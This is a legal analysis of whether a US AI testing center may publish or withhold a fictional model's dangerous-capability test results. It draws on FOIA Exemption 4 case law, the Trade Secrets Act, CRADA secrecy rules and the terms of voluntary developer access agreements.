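A developer's best argument is that testers discover a capability but do not create it. The developer paid for the training, and the ability was already in the model when the Center received it. In a 2023 dispute over draft agreements between the FAA and a union, a New York trial judge asked who was the source of the information "in the first instance", not who had written the document, according to the Department of Justice's *Smolen v. FAA* (2023). By that standard a capability, like the sugar in the raisin, seems to come from the company and not the tester. The developer can also point out that the Center learned of the capability only because the company chose to lend the model, whereas outsiders could have tested the VA's hearing aids for themselves. And the Supreme Court explained in *Argus Leader* that the balance FOIA strikes may include giving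 companies enough assurance to cooperate with federal programmes, and voluntary testing depends entirely on that cooperation.

The Center would reply that it had not "obtained" the score, because an agency can obtain only what somebody else already has, and the developer did not have it. The score of 4 out of 10 also depends on the tools and attempts that the testers allowed, much more than a moisture reading depends on the inspector. Under *Bloomberg*, the government has not obtained a fact from a company just because readers can infer something about the company from it. Finally, if lending a sample were enough to make the findings private, any manufacturer could keep a government test secret by supplying the product free, which Croake wanted to avoid.

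The Center has the better argument for a score that federal staff produced with their own tasks, though *Lion Raisins* makes the outcome uncertain. Its argument weakens as the developer contributes more. If the company's engineers wrote the instructions that made the attack succeed, a court might compare the test to the government research in *Freeman v. Bureau of Land Management* (2007), an Oregon mining case. The judge found that the research relied so heavily on a company's data that it was not truly independent. If the two sides work under a CRADA, its own secrecy rules may also protect results they produce jointly.

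The Trade Secrets Act could still bar officials from publishing a score that was not "obtained from a person," because the Act has no such requirement. Croake held that the Act did not apply to the hearing-aid scores because anyone with the right facilities could have produced the same data. That reason does not apply to a model that only the developer and the government can test. A judge who followed his reasoning on both statutes could therefore conclude that a pre-release score is outside Exemption 4 but possibly covered by the Act. The Center might then be able to release the score in response to a request but not on its own initiative.

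### The three layers in the fictional case

The easiest information to classify is what the developer supplied, which includes the model, its documentation, the release date, and the fact that an unreleased model exists and is being tested. In 2015 a Washington trial judge held that the names of companies in a federal security pilot programme were "obtained from a person", even where they appeared only in officials' emails to each other. In 2021 another judge there ruled that an oil refinery's status as an applicant for a regulatory exemption came from the refinery, but she distinguished that status from the result of the application. An official who says that Company X's unreleased model completed the attack in 4 of 10 runs is therefore disclosing a score that is probably the government's, along with a name and a product that came from the developer.

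Test data is harder, because the score and the transcripts need separate treatment. The testers produce the score by counting, but the transcripts contain text the model generated. Those replies come from the company if the model runs on the developer's servers during the test, and from inside the government if the Center runs it on its own computers. A court would probably not let the answer depend on where the model ran, just as the answer in Croake did not depend on who had paid for the hearing aids. But any hidden reasoning in the transcripts shows more of the developer's work than a count of successes does, and the *Flyers Rights* decision gives a developer good grounds to argue that readers could extrapolate from it.

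The Center's conclusions are its own work, unless they repeat something from the other layers. In 1999 a Washington trial judge ordered an agency to disclose a government audit because it did more than summarize or reformulate what outsiders had supplied. The Center's judgement that a model is dangerous also goes well beyond what the developer supplied.

### Four statements, from a bare warning to a transcript

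The officials could put the result to the public in four ways, each more detailed than the one before.

| What the Center publishes | Company's claim before release | Company's claim after release |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning: "An AI system can now take over a company network without human help." | Very weak | Negligible |
| Capability level: "Company X's new model is in our highest category for cyberattacks." | Weak on the category, strong on the model's existence if X has not announced it | Weak |
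| Numerical score: "Company X's new model completed the attack in 4 of 10 runs." | Moderate under Exemption 4, stronger under the Trade Secrets Act | Weak if outsiders can repeat the test, moderate if they cannot |
| Full transcripts of the ten runs | Strong | Strong for hidden reasoning, weak for replies that any customer could get |

Robinson noted in the plywood case that much commercial information is exempt only because it is linked to a particular business, and that without the link it becomes mere statistics. A developer could still object that specialists would guess its identity from a bare warning that doesn't name it. Courts have accepted that possibility in principle but expect evidence. Once several models on the market can carry out the attack, the warning no longer points to a particular developer.

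**Capability level.** A capability level is even more clearly the government's work than a score, because the Center would design the categories and decide where each model belongs. It also reveals less to rivals, since a category may cover a wide range of performance. The closest precedent is Croake, where the VA's quality scores were withheld because buyers might misread a ranking. Publishing a level could also reveal an unannounced model, but the Center can avoid this by waiting for the developer to announce it. After that, the company's main complaint would be about its reputation, which Exemption 4 does not protect.

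**Numerical score.** Before release, both sides' arguments about who owns a score apply. The developer can also argue that a score of 4 out of 10 gives rivals a precise target, which strengthens its claim under the Trade Secrets Act even if Exemption 4 does not apply. After release, the answer depends on which version the Center tested. If the public version can also complete the attack, outsiders can discover that themselves, and Croake's reason for setting the Act aside applies again. If the public version refuses at the first step, the Center's figure remains secret.

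The developer's claim is strongest for full transcripts, because a rival could learn from them how the model planned, which mistakes it made and how it recovered. Releasing the model weakens the claim only for text that ordinary customers could also obtain. FOIA requires an agency to disclose any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so the Center could remove the hidden reasoning and the working attack methods, and publish the tasks its own staff wrote and the point at which each run succeeded or failed.

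## When may an agency refuse a public records request for test results?

Suppose a journalist hears about the 20-step attack and asks the Center for its records under FOIA. To refuse under Exemption 4, the agency must prove that the exemption covers the records. For any request made after 30 June 2016, it must also prove that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects, or that the law prohibits disclosure. Much depends on whether the information is "confidential", a term that FOIA does not define and that judges have interpreted differently over time.

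### The competitive-harm test

In 1974 the D.C. Circuit defined confidential information in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, a dispute over companies that ran concessions in national parks. Information was confidential if disclosing it was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future, or to cause substantial harm to the competitive position of its supplier. Other appeals courts adopted versions of the test. The test could be slow to apply. *National Parks* itself went back to the trial court for days of hearings on the competition facing two concession companies, was appealed again, and was sent back a second time.

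The D.C. Circuit reconsidered the test in 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The judges kept it mainly out of respect for precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, and confined it to information that companies had to give the government. Information that a company supplied voluntarily was exempt if the company did not customarily release it to the public, and the agency did not have to show any harm.

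AI developers lend their models voluntarily. Under the 1992 rule, at least in the D.C. Circuit, the Center could therefore have withheld whatever a developer supplied without predicting what competitors would do with it. If Congress had required developers to submit their models, the stricter *National Parks* test would have applied, and journalists could have obtained the information more easily. That difference ended in 2019, so a bill that makes testing mandatory would not by itself give requesters access to more of the results.

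### The food-stamp case

The change came in the Supreme Court case *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the name and address of every shop in the national food-stamp programme, along with each shop's annual food-stamp sales for the fiscal years 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the sales figures.

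At a two-day trial, the department's witnesses explained that retailers use estimates of rivals' sales to choose sites for new stores, and that the actual figures would make those estimates much more accurate. The newspaper called no fact witnesses. It did not dispute that the retailers kept the figures private, and argued only that any competitive harm would not be substantial. The judge agreed and ordered disclosure. The department decided not to appeal and told the retailers, and a trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, took over the case. It lost in the Eighth Circuit but won 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

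Justice Gorsuch began with what "confidential" ordinarily meant when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. Dictionaries of the period defined it as "private" or "secret", and none mentioned competitive harm. They suggested two possible conditions: that the owner customarily keeps the information private, and that the recipient gives some assurance of keeping it secret. Gorsuch criticised the *National Parks* judges for turning to the legislative history before the text, and for relying on what witnesses had told Congress years earlier about a different bill that never became law.

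The newspaper gave three reasons to keep the old test. It argued that "confidential commercial information" was an established legal term limited to information whose disclosure would cause competitive harm, but that phrase does not appear in Exemption 4. It also noted that Congress had used similar words in statutes passed after *National Parks*. Gorsuch replied that those later statutes could not show what Congress meant in 1966, and that Congress had never re-enacted the exemption itself. Finally, the newspaper argued that courts should read FOIA's exemptions narrowly. The majority instead gave them a "fair reading", because it considered the exemptions as much a part of FOIA's purpose as the duty to disclose.

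The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Information that an owner shares freely cannot qualify. The justices did not decide whether private information loses its protection when the government gives no assurance, because the department had long promised retailers that it would keep their figures private.

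The decision restored only the department's discretion to withhold the figures. The newspaper argued that the retailers had nothing to gain from winning, since the department could still choose to publish. The Court disagreed because the government had stated unequivocally that it would not disclose the figures unless a court ordered it to. A developer cannot always count on such a commitment, especially when Center officials want to publish.

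Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that *National Parks* had gone too far but would still have required the government to show that disclosure would cause genuine harm, beyond embarrassment, to the owner's economic or business interests. He argued that FOIA, a tool for examining dealings between government and business, should not be unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so". Voluntary AI testing raises this concern because the agency and the developer can supply the assurance of privacy by signing an agreement.

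*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan 2024) argues that the decision has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information from journalists and watchdog groups. It also suggests that the interpretations of Exemption 4 in two later appeals court decisions could limit this effect. Since 2019, requesters have had more success disputing whether records meet the exemption's other terms than disputing whether they are "confidential". They can also use the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm to argue for disclosure.

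### The Justice Department's three questions

The Justice Department, which advises other agencies on FOIA, published a *Step-by-Step Guide* for applying *Argus Leader*. Under the guide, an agency answers up to three questions to determine whether commercial or financial information is confidential.

1. Does the supplier customarily keep the information private or closely held? If not, the information is not confidential.
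2. Did the government expressly or implicitly assure the supplier of confidentiality when it received the information? If so, the information is confidential.
3. If there was no assurance, did the government indicate at the time that it would publish the information? If it gave no such indication, the information is still confidential. If it did, the supplier could not reasonably have expected secrecy, and the information is not confidential unless some other factor outweighs this.

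In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court left open whether a company's information stays confidential if the government never promised to keep it private. The Justice Department's guide mostly favors companies on this question, because it treats the information as protected when the government said nothing about whether it would disclose it. The guide is advice and does not bind judges.

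An express assurance can be a letter to the company, a notice on an agency's website or a regulation. An implied one can come from an agency's long history of protecting similar records. But a company would not normally have reason to expect secrecy for records of a kind that the agency has always disclosed. The accompanying guidance adds that the price the government pays for goods reflects the government's own actions, which will often weaken a company's claim to secrecy. The Center could similarly argue that its own conclusions reflect government action.

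In the fictional case, the nondisclosure terms would probably settle the second question in the developer's favour, provided that they cover the test results and not only the material the developer hands over. The Center has more control over the outcome before it promises confidentiality, because the Department of Justice accepts that a company loses confidentiality if the agency told it beforehand that it would publish. The Center could announce that it will release a score for every model it tests once the model goes on sale, and write the same condition into its agreements. This advance notice would also make section 1905 a smaller obstacle.

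### How clear must the warning be?

The Boeing 737 MAX litigation is the closest parallel to AI safety testing, because a government agency had examined a dangerous product and outsiders wanted to check the agency's work. Boeing had told the FAA that the aircraft's new flight-control software would operate only in a rare manoeuvre. An employee discovered that it also operated at speeds reached in ordinary flight, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the software. After the two crashes, the FAA reviewed the aircraft for 20 months, and Flyers Rights wanted the documents behind that review.

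According to the trial court's opinion in *Flyers Rights Educ. Fund*, the FAA listed 108 documents. It released five in full and 22 without the names of junior Boeing staff. It blacked out parts of 38 under Exemption 4, in some cases together with the personal privacy exemption, and withheld 37 entirely on the same grounds.

Flyers Rights argued on appeal that Boeing could not have expected secrecy. The head of the FAA had told a House committee that transparency and "open and honest communication" were keys to restoring public trust, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject". Both sides accepted that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if it hands over documents after the agency has explicitly said it will disclose them. Tatel (2023) held in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* that these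 statements fell far short of telling Boeing its documents would be disclosed. The FAA's own policy also forbade staff to release a manufacturer's proprietary data without written permission.

General commitments to openness from the Center or a developer's chief executive would fail for the same reason. A notice would have to identify the results the Center meant to publish, and the developer would have to see that notice before lending the model.

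The group also invoked a doctrine that forbids agencies to develop "secret law", meaning rules they apply but do not publish. It argued that Boeing's methods for showing compliance with safety regulations had become part of the law. Tatel noted that no court had used the doctrine to limit Exemption 4. He did not need to decide whether it could, because Boeing's methods bound nobody else. The argument would be stronger against an unpublished threshold that officials used to decide which AI models fall under a rule, because the threshold would affect every developer.

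The deception of regulators did not affect the result. Once the FAA had shown that the documents were Boeing's confidential commercial information, the public's interest in checking a safety decision did not count against withholding them. The Center would find it harder to withhold its own files, because the withheld Boeing records were almost entirely the manufacturer's technical data and methods, while much of a file on the 20-step attack would be the testers' own work.

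### Is a dangerous capability "commercial"?

This part of Exemption 4 does not cover secret information that is neither commercial nor financial. The nonprofit Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked the Justice Department for records of how the Bureau of Prisons bought pentobarbital, a drug for federal executions. The Bureau withheld anything that could identify its suppliers. The trial judge upheld part of the government's case, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in January 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ* (2023). JURIST's *US federal prison agency loses appeal to withhold names of lethal injection* (2023) reports that the court limited the exemption to information about "the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit". The government had not shown that the suppliers' names met that description.

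CREW's win on appeal mainly forced the government to explain itself better. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge accepted that the companies' names were commercial because disclosing them would reveal that the companies had sold a product or service to the government. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar. 31, 2024* (2024) adds that she also protected certain contract terms, since readers could combine them with public information to identify the suppliers.

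In 2025 the Ninth Circuit went further in the requester's favour in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*. A news organisation had asked for federal contractors' reports on the make-up of their workforces, the same sort of record as in *Chrysler* and *CNA*. The court held that information is commercial if it is an object of commerce or has commerce as its subject. It found no evidence in the record that workforce figures alone revealed a contractor's production details or profits, so the government had to release the reports. Under this test, the insurers in *CNA* would now lose in the Ninth Circuit even if they had kept their figures secret.

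A requester could use the Ninth Circuit's reasoning against an AI developer, because a success rate of 4 in 10 reveals neither how the company builds its models nor what it earns. The developer would answer that the score describes a product it is about to sell. The Second Circuit has treated unpublished drug-trial results as commercial simply because they related to the development of a new drug, and a pre-release evaluation is similar. The developer would probably win this point, although its argument is weaker for a bare conclusion that a model is dangerous than for a detailed account of what the model can do.

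### Foreseeable harm

Congress added the foreseeable-harm rule in 2016 because it thought agencies were using the exemptions even when disclosure would do no damage. The wording closely follows a Justice Department memorandum of March 2009, written after President Obama told agencies to presume in favour of disclosure. The Supreme Court did not apply the rule in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request predated it. For newer requests, the rule restores some of the harm requirement that the Court removed from the meaning of "confidential" in that case.

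*Seife v. FDA* (Chin, 2022) was the first appeals court opinion to apply the rule to Exemption 4. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records on Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. The manufacturer, Sarepta, had tested it in two studies of the same 12 patients. The FDA's reviewers unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the studies, but a senior official overruled them. The agency gave Seife more than 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of the study reports. On appeal, he conceded that those parts fell within Exemption 4 and disputed only whether releasing them would cause harm.

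The judges first had to decide which interest the exemption protects, and trial courts had disagreed. A judge in Washington had held that it protects the company's economic or business interests, while a judge in northern California had held that it protects confidentiality itself. Under the second reading the agency always wins, because disclosure necessarily ends confidentiality.

The Second Circuit rejected the California view because it would have made the 2016 rule redundant. It held that the exemption protects the supplier's commercial or financial interests in information of a type that its owner keeps confidential. The agency must therefore explain, in reasonably specific detail, how disclosure would damage those interests. The court also rejected Seife's proposal to measure harm by the fall in the information's economic value, because the text did not require a calculation.

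The government met the standard without much difficulty. A Sarepta executive said rivals could use the data to take shortcuts in their research, design their own studies or predict the company's next moves. Seife's own expert, a former FDA official, conceded that the results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court reasoned that in a highly competitive industry any benefit to rivals must harm Sarepta, and that Seife's evidence at most challenged the size of that harm. It added that FOIA has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health.

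An AI developer could produce similar evidence. An executive would say that competitors could learn from the score what is possible and where to direct their computing power, and the requester would need an expert to contradict that, not just a claim that it is exaggerated. The developer might also predict that customers will avoid a model the government has called dangerous. *CNA* ruled out harm from bad publicity, but it was applying the old competitive-harm test, and the Second Circuit spoke more broadly of "commercial or financial harm". Breyer would also have counted a loss of customers. A requester would reply that the protected interest is in the secret information, and that a company has no legitimate interest in keeping buyers ignorant of a danger. The court in *Seife* did not have to resolve this, because Sarepta's case rested on what its competitors would gain.

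### "Prohibited by law" and the Trade Secrets Act

An agency can satisfy the 2016 rule without showing harm if the law prohibits disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act is the obvious law to cite, and *CNA* held that it covers at least everything within Exemption 4. If the Act therefore prohibits the release of every Exemption 4 record, an agency never has to prove harm to withhold one, and the dispute over harm in *Seife* was unnecessary.

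Requesters have a good textual argument that the Trade Secrets Act does not always satisfy the 2016 rule. Congress stated that the rule does not require disclosure of records covered by Exemption 3, which applies where another statute requires secrecy, but it made no similar exception for Exemption 4. The Second Circuit relied on that contrast when it held that the rule places an additional burden on agencies in Exemption 4 cases. Agencies would face no additional burden if the Trade Secrets Act always satisfied the rule.

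The Act's wording also helps requesters, because it prohibits only disclosures "not authorized by law", and a release that FOIA requires is authorised. The two statutes are circular, because FOIA requires an agency to release a record whose release would be harmless unless the Act prohibits it, and the Act does not prohibit the release if FOIA requires it.

The result depends on whether a judge considers the Trade Secrets Act or harm first. A judge who starts with the Act will find that it prohibits disclosure and end the inquiry there. One who starts with harm, and finds none, will conclude that FOIA requires disclosure and that the Act therefore allows it. Starting with harm seems the better reading, since it leaves the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule some effect on business records. The trial judge in *Seife* ruled that disclosure would be either illegal or harmful. The Second Circuit upheld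 the decision on harm alone and expressly declined to consider whether disclosure would be illegal.

Officials have a personal reason to rely first on the Trade Secrets Act when refusing a request. Wrongly withholding a score exposes the agency to a lawsuit, but an official who wrongly releases one risks prosecution and dismissal. A valid regulation authorising the Center to release test results would remove that risk. The agency could then no longer rely on the Act and would have to show that disclosure would cause harm each time it withheld results.

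The 2016 rule applies only when an agency withholds something under FOIA, so it gives the Center no power to publish a score that nobody has requested, even if releasing it would cause no harm.

### The journalist's request

The answer depends partly on when the request is made and when the agency decides it. According to Chin, courts judge a refusal on the facts at the time the agency made it. If the Center refuses in the week before the launch, later publicity about the model will not make that refusal wrong, and the journalist should ask again once the model is on sale. If the Center waits until its 20-day deadline to decide, the model will already be on sale, and the Center must consider what has become public.

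| Question about the score of 4 out of 10 | Decision before release | Decision after release |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government obtain it from a person? | Disputed, and the Center has the better argument that it did not | The same |
| Is it commercial? | Probably | Probably |
| Does the developer keep it private? | Yes | Yes for the version without safeguards, unless the developer has published similar results |
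| Did the government promise privacy? | Yes, if the agreement covers results | The same, unless the promise ends at launch |
| Would disclosure foreseeably harm the developer? | Easy to show, since rivals would learn of an unannounced capability | Harder to show, especially if the public version can also complete the attack |

The first row matters most because, if a judge accepts that the Center produced the score itself, the agency cannot withhold it as the developer's confidential information, regardless of the developer's privacy or the promise. The remaining rows matter only if the judge treats the score as the developer's information, as *Lion Raisins* might suggest. In that case, the agency would very probably win before release. After release, it would need evidence about the version without safeguards, such as a statement that competitors could still use the figure to judge how much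 the developer's training had achieved. A general fear of embarrassment would be weak evidence of commercial harm.

Whether hiding the developer's name protects the developer can depend on how the request is worded. If the journalist asks for "all cyberattack evaluations completed this month", the Center can release a score without naming the developer. But if he asks for the evaluation of Company X's new model, any document the Center sends him will confirm that the model exists and that the government tested it.

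### What a partial release could show

Courts presume that an agency has released everything it could reasonably separate ("segregate") from the exempt parts of a record. A requester needs some evidence to rebut this, and Flyers Rights failed because it only asserted that the FAA could have released more.

The Boeing case shows how little an agency may release. A Boeing paralegal told the court that even tables of contents gave rivals a "roadmap" to how the company obtained certification. The FAA said that further editing would leave only single or partial sentences, meaningless without their context. But the agency had checked Boeing's objections itself, and Boeing withdrew the ones it rejected. Of the documents that contained the FAA's own comments, the agency released two in edited form and withheld two others completely. Tatel took this as a sign that the FAA could tell comments that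 exposed Boeing's information from those that did not.

Suppose the Center's report on the fictional model has a summary, a description of the simulated network, a section on the developer's documentation, ten annotated transcripts and an assessment of the danger. Before the launch, a journalist who had asked for all recent cyberattack evaluations might receive the description of the network, the number of runs, the scoring rules and the assessment without the developer's name. The Center would black out the documentation and most of the transcripts, and probably the score too if it treated the score as the developer's information. After the launch, the Center could release the assessment with the developer's name. Whether it could also release the score would depend on the dispute over the version without safeguards.

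How much of a report is left after redaction also depends on how the testers write it. If they mix the developer's documentation into every paragraph of their analysis, the agency can fairly say that nothing meaningful remains once it has removed the company's information. Putting that documentation in an appendix and stating the findings separately makes it much harder to justify withholding the whole report.

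## What do the voluntary access agreements say about publication?

Officials can withhold the score of 4 out of 10 more easily if the Center promised the developer it would keep the score private. Any such promise would be in the access agreement, but no U.S. agreement appears to have been published in full. Officials have announced five, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and have described each only briefly. Outsiders have to infer the terms on publication from the statute on federal research agreements and from the practice of other testers.

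### What officials have announced

The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls each one a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a statement of what the parties intend to do together that may or may not be legally binding. The MOUs gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement did not mention publishing results. NIST kept the MOUs themselves private because of "commercial sensitivities", according to a spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

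When NIST announced the other three agreements in May 2026, it said the Center had renegotiated the first two to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson called the renegotiated versions "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, while NIST called the three new documents "agreements". Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link first produced an error message and later redirected to the Center's site.

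| Subject | What officials have stated | What outsiders can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The Center tests models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | How long it may keep a model or its documentation |
| Recipients of findings | Developers get feedback, and evaluators from other agencies may take part | Whether the Center may tell the public |
| Legal form | The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are MOUs | The form of the other three, and whether any of the five is legally a CRADA |
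| Secrecy | In 2024, NIST treated the memoranda themselves as commercially sensitive | Which information the parties must keep secret, and for how long |
| Renegotiation | The Center revised the first two agreements by May 2026 | Whether their secrecy terms changed |

NIST wrote in a 2026 press release that the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within government. That list does not mention the public, but a press release need not list every permitted use, so the omission is weak evidence that the agreements ban publication.

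The original memoranda appear to have allowed some publication. In late 2024, the Center and UK AISI published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports do not show whether the Center had a right to publish or had to ask permission each time. They also predate the renegotiation, which may have made the terms stricter or looser.

FOIA requests have not filled the gap. On 7 August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy wrote to several agencies about the framework for reviewing models under the June executive order. Its letters to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the White House science office list six categories of records, including the text of the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority for it, but not the Center's access agreements (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

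The group sued on 1 September, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The first release was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, and that the pages revealed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

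A request for the access agreements themselves might be more likely to succeed. A developer could fairly object to releasing model names, launch schedules or security details, but it would find it harder to explain how a rival could benefit from a clause on who approves a publication. In the CREW case on execution drugs, the judge protected some contract terms because readers could have identified the suppliers from them. That reason does not apply here, because NIST has already named all five companies.

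### The clauses that decide publication

Six kinds of clause would largely determine whether the Center could publish its score in the fictional case.

The first is the definition of confidential information. A narrow definition covers only what the developer supplies and marks as confidential. The documentation and the release date would then be confidential, but the score would not, because the developer never supplied it. The transcripts would be harder to classify, since no one marks a model's replies as confidential when they are generated. A broad definition might cover "all information arising from the evaluation", which would include the score, the transcripts and the Center's conclusion that the model is dangerous.

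Secrecy agreements also commonly exclude information that is already public, that the recipient already knew, or that the recipient develops independently. The Center could argue that it developed the score independently, with its own task and staff. The developer would reply that nobody could have produced the score without the model it lent. If an agreement used the standard exclusion without mentioning test results, both sides would have a plausible case.

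A review clause lets the developer read a report before the Center publishes it. Under a limited clause, the developer may only identify its own confidential information, so it could have a launch date removed but not a finding. Under a stronger clause, the Center needs the developer's approval of the text, so the developer can also object to a finding.

In its 2025 report on GPT-5, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Readers could not have taken OpenAI's approval into account when judging the report if the agreement had also kept the review secret.

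The time allowed for review can matter as much as its scope. If the fictional developer had 30 days to comment on a draft it received today, the Center could not publish until 16 days after the launch.

An agreement that requires the developer's consent to publish can treat silence as approval after a deadline, or as refusal. It can also forbid the developer to withhold consent unreasonably, which would at least require a reason other than bad publicity. Even without a consent clause, a Center that wants to keep testing has a reason to ask for permission it does not legally need, because the developer may decline to lend its next model.

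A notice clause requires the Center to tell the developer when someone requests its records. Since 1987, an executive order has generally required federal agencies to do this when a FOIA request covers confidential commercial information. An agreement can also require notice before the Center publishes something nobody requested, such as ten days' warning before it issues a statement. The clause gives the developer time to object, but does not allow the Center to withhold records that FOIA requires it to release.

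How long the secrecy promise lasts matters especially for AI models, because developers replace them quickly. A promise that ends at launch would delay the Center's announcement by two weeks, while a five-year promise would probably outlast the product. A clause that ends the promise "when the information becomes public" may not let the Center publish even after launch, because outsiders cannot obtain the version it tested, which had no safeguards.

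Finally, a return clause requires the Center to give back or delete what it received. For the model and its documentation, this is a sensible precaution against theft. If the clause also covered transcripts, the Center might no longer have them when a journalist asked for them, and FOIA covers only records an agency has when it looks for them. Federal records law limits this risk by barring agencies from destroying their own records just because a company wants them to. But if the test ran on the developer's servers, the developer may have complete logs while the Center has only what its testers saved.

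### If the agreements are CRADAs

15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7) sets two secrecy rules for cooperative research and development agreements, one that applies whatever the parties agree and one that the laboratory may choose to apply.

Under the mandatory rule in subparagraph (A) of the U.S. Code provision, no trade secret or confidential commercial information obtained from the outside partner during the research "shall be disclosed". The rule uses Exemption 4's definition of protected information. The statute would therefore bar the Center from publishing the developer's confidential documentation and release date.

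This ban is stricter than the Trade Secrets Act because it has no exception for disclosures "authorized by law". Section 272 gives the Center's parent agency a general power to share research, but the Center would struggle to use that power to override a specific ban on disclosing a research partner's secrets. The Commerce Department could not override the ban by regulation either. The ban also appears to bring the developer's material under FOIA's Exemption 3, so the agency could withhold it without showing foreseeable harm.

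But subparagraph (A) covers only information obtained "from a non-Federal party", so it leaves open whether a score counted by federal testers belongs to the developer. Subparagraph (B) largely avoids that question because it covers information that "results from research and development activities" under the statute, and its wording is not limited to results the two sides produce jointly. The director of the laboratory would decide in four steps whether to protect a result.

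1. Did the information result from research and development under the statute? The ten runs and their score would qualify if the testing counts as research.
2. Would Exemption 4 cover the information if the partner had supplied it? The director has to treat the score as if it had come from the developer. A score that reveals an unannounced capability would probably pass, while a general warning about AI systems probably would not.
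3. Should the laboratory protect it? The statute says that the director "may" do so, so the director can also decide to publish.
4. For how long? The limit is normally five years after the information was developed.

The available protections include exemption from FOIA. If the Center's testers finished counting on 1 December 2026, the director could withhold the score until 1 December 2031, even if it was entirely the government's own work. Croake's reasoning about the hearing aids would ordinarily help a requester, but it would not matter here because Congress allowed this protection for results that the government did not obtain from a company.

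The director could also protect the score for just the two weeks until the developer launched its model. The agreement might remove that choice by guaranteeing the full five years in advance. A developer that knew the statute would have good reason to ask for this before lending an unreleased model.

Officials at the Center might not make this decision alone. The White House recently asked them to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The CRADA statute gives the laboratory's director the power to protect results, but the director's superiors can still influence its use.

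In 2021, Congress allowed agencies to authorise longer protection, up to 30 years, if the nature of the information, "including nuclear technology", could reasonably require that long to reach commercialisation. Under the *Interim General Guidance Regarding Up to Thirty-Year Protected CRADA Information*, which the Energy Department wrote for its own programmes, laboratories and their partners may request the extension for certain categories of information. The reason for the extension does not apply in the fictional case, because the developer will start selling the model in two weeks.

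### If they are memoranda of understanding

The statute defines a CRADA as "any agreement" between a federal laboratory and an outside party that meets certain conditions, so an agreement's title does not settle whether it is one. The government must contribute resources such as staff, services or equipment, but no money. The outside party must also contribute resources, which can include money or intellectual property. The work must be specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. The agreement must not be a procurement contract or a "cooperative agreement", a separate type of federal funding arrangement.

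The access agreements seem close to being cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The Center provides testers and simulated networks, the developer lends a model, and NIST described the 2024 arrangements as collaborative research. However, testing a finished product for dangerous abilities might not be research or development "specified" in an agreement, especially if the memorandum of understanding (MOU) only sets out a framework and the parties choose tests as new models appear. The CRADA statute also has rules about who owns inventions, and an MOU without such rules would suggest that the parties did not intend a CRADA. The statute preserves agencies' other powers, so NIST could argue that it made the agreements under its general research authority.

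According to NIST's website, the Center has signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and an MOU with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The MOU is between two government bodies, and a CRADA by definition requires at least one non-federal party, so the difference in labels is less informative than it seems.

The statute requires each agency to keep a record of all its CRADAs. A journalist could request that record to find out whether the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are CRADAs. If they were missing from it, the government could not easily claim later that CRADA rules protected their results. A list of agreements also contains much less commercial information than the agreements do.

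| Question | The agreement is a CRADA | The agreement is an MOU outside the CRADA statute |
|---|---|---|
| May the Center disclose the developer's confidential documentation? | No, under subparagraph (A) | No, unless another law authorises it |
| May it refuse a FOIA request for the score of 4 out of 10? | Yes, for up to five years, if the director protects the score | Only if Exemption 4 covers a score that the Center produced |
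| Must it show foreseeable harm? | Probably not for the developer's secrets or for protected results | Yes, unless the Trade Secrets Act prohibits release |
| Could a new regulation authorise publication? | Possibly for results, but not for the developer's secrets | Possibly for both, if § 272 gives the Commerce Department the power |

An MOU therefore gives the Center more ways to publish than a CRADA does, at least if neither addresses publication. The difference matters most for the score when a journalist requests it. The Center can choose not to publish the score under either agreement, but an MOU alone gives it no statutory power to withhold its own results from a requester for five years.

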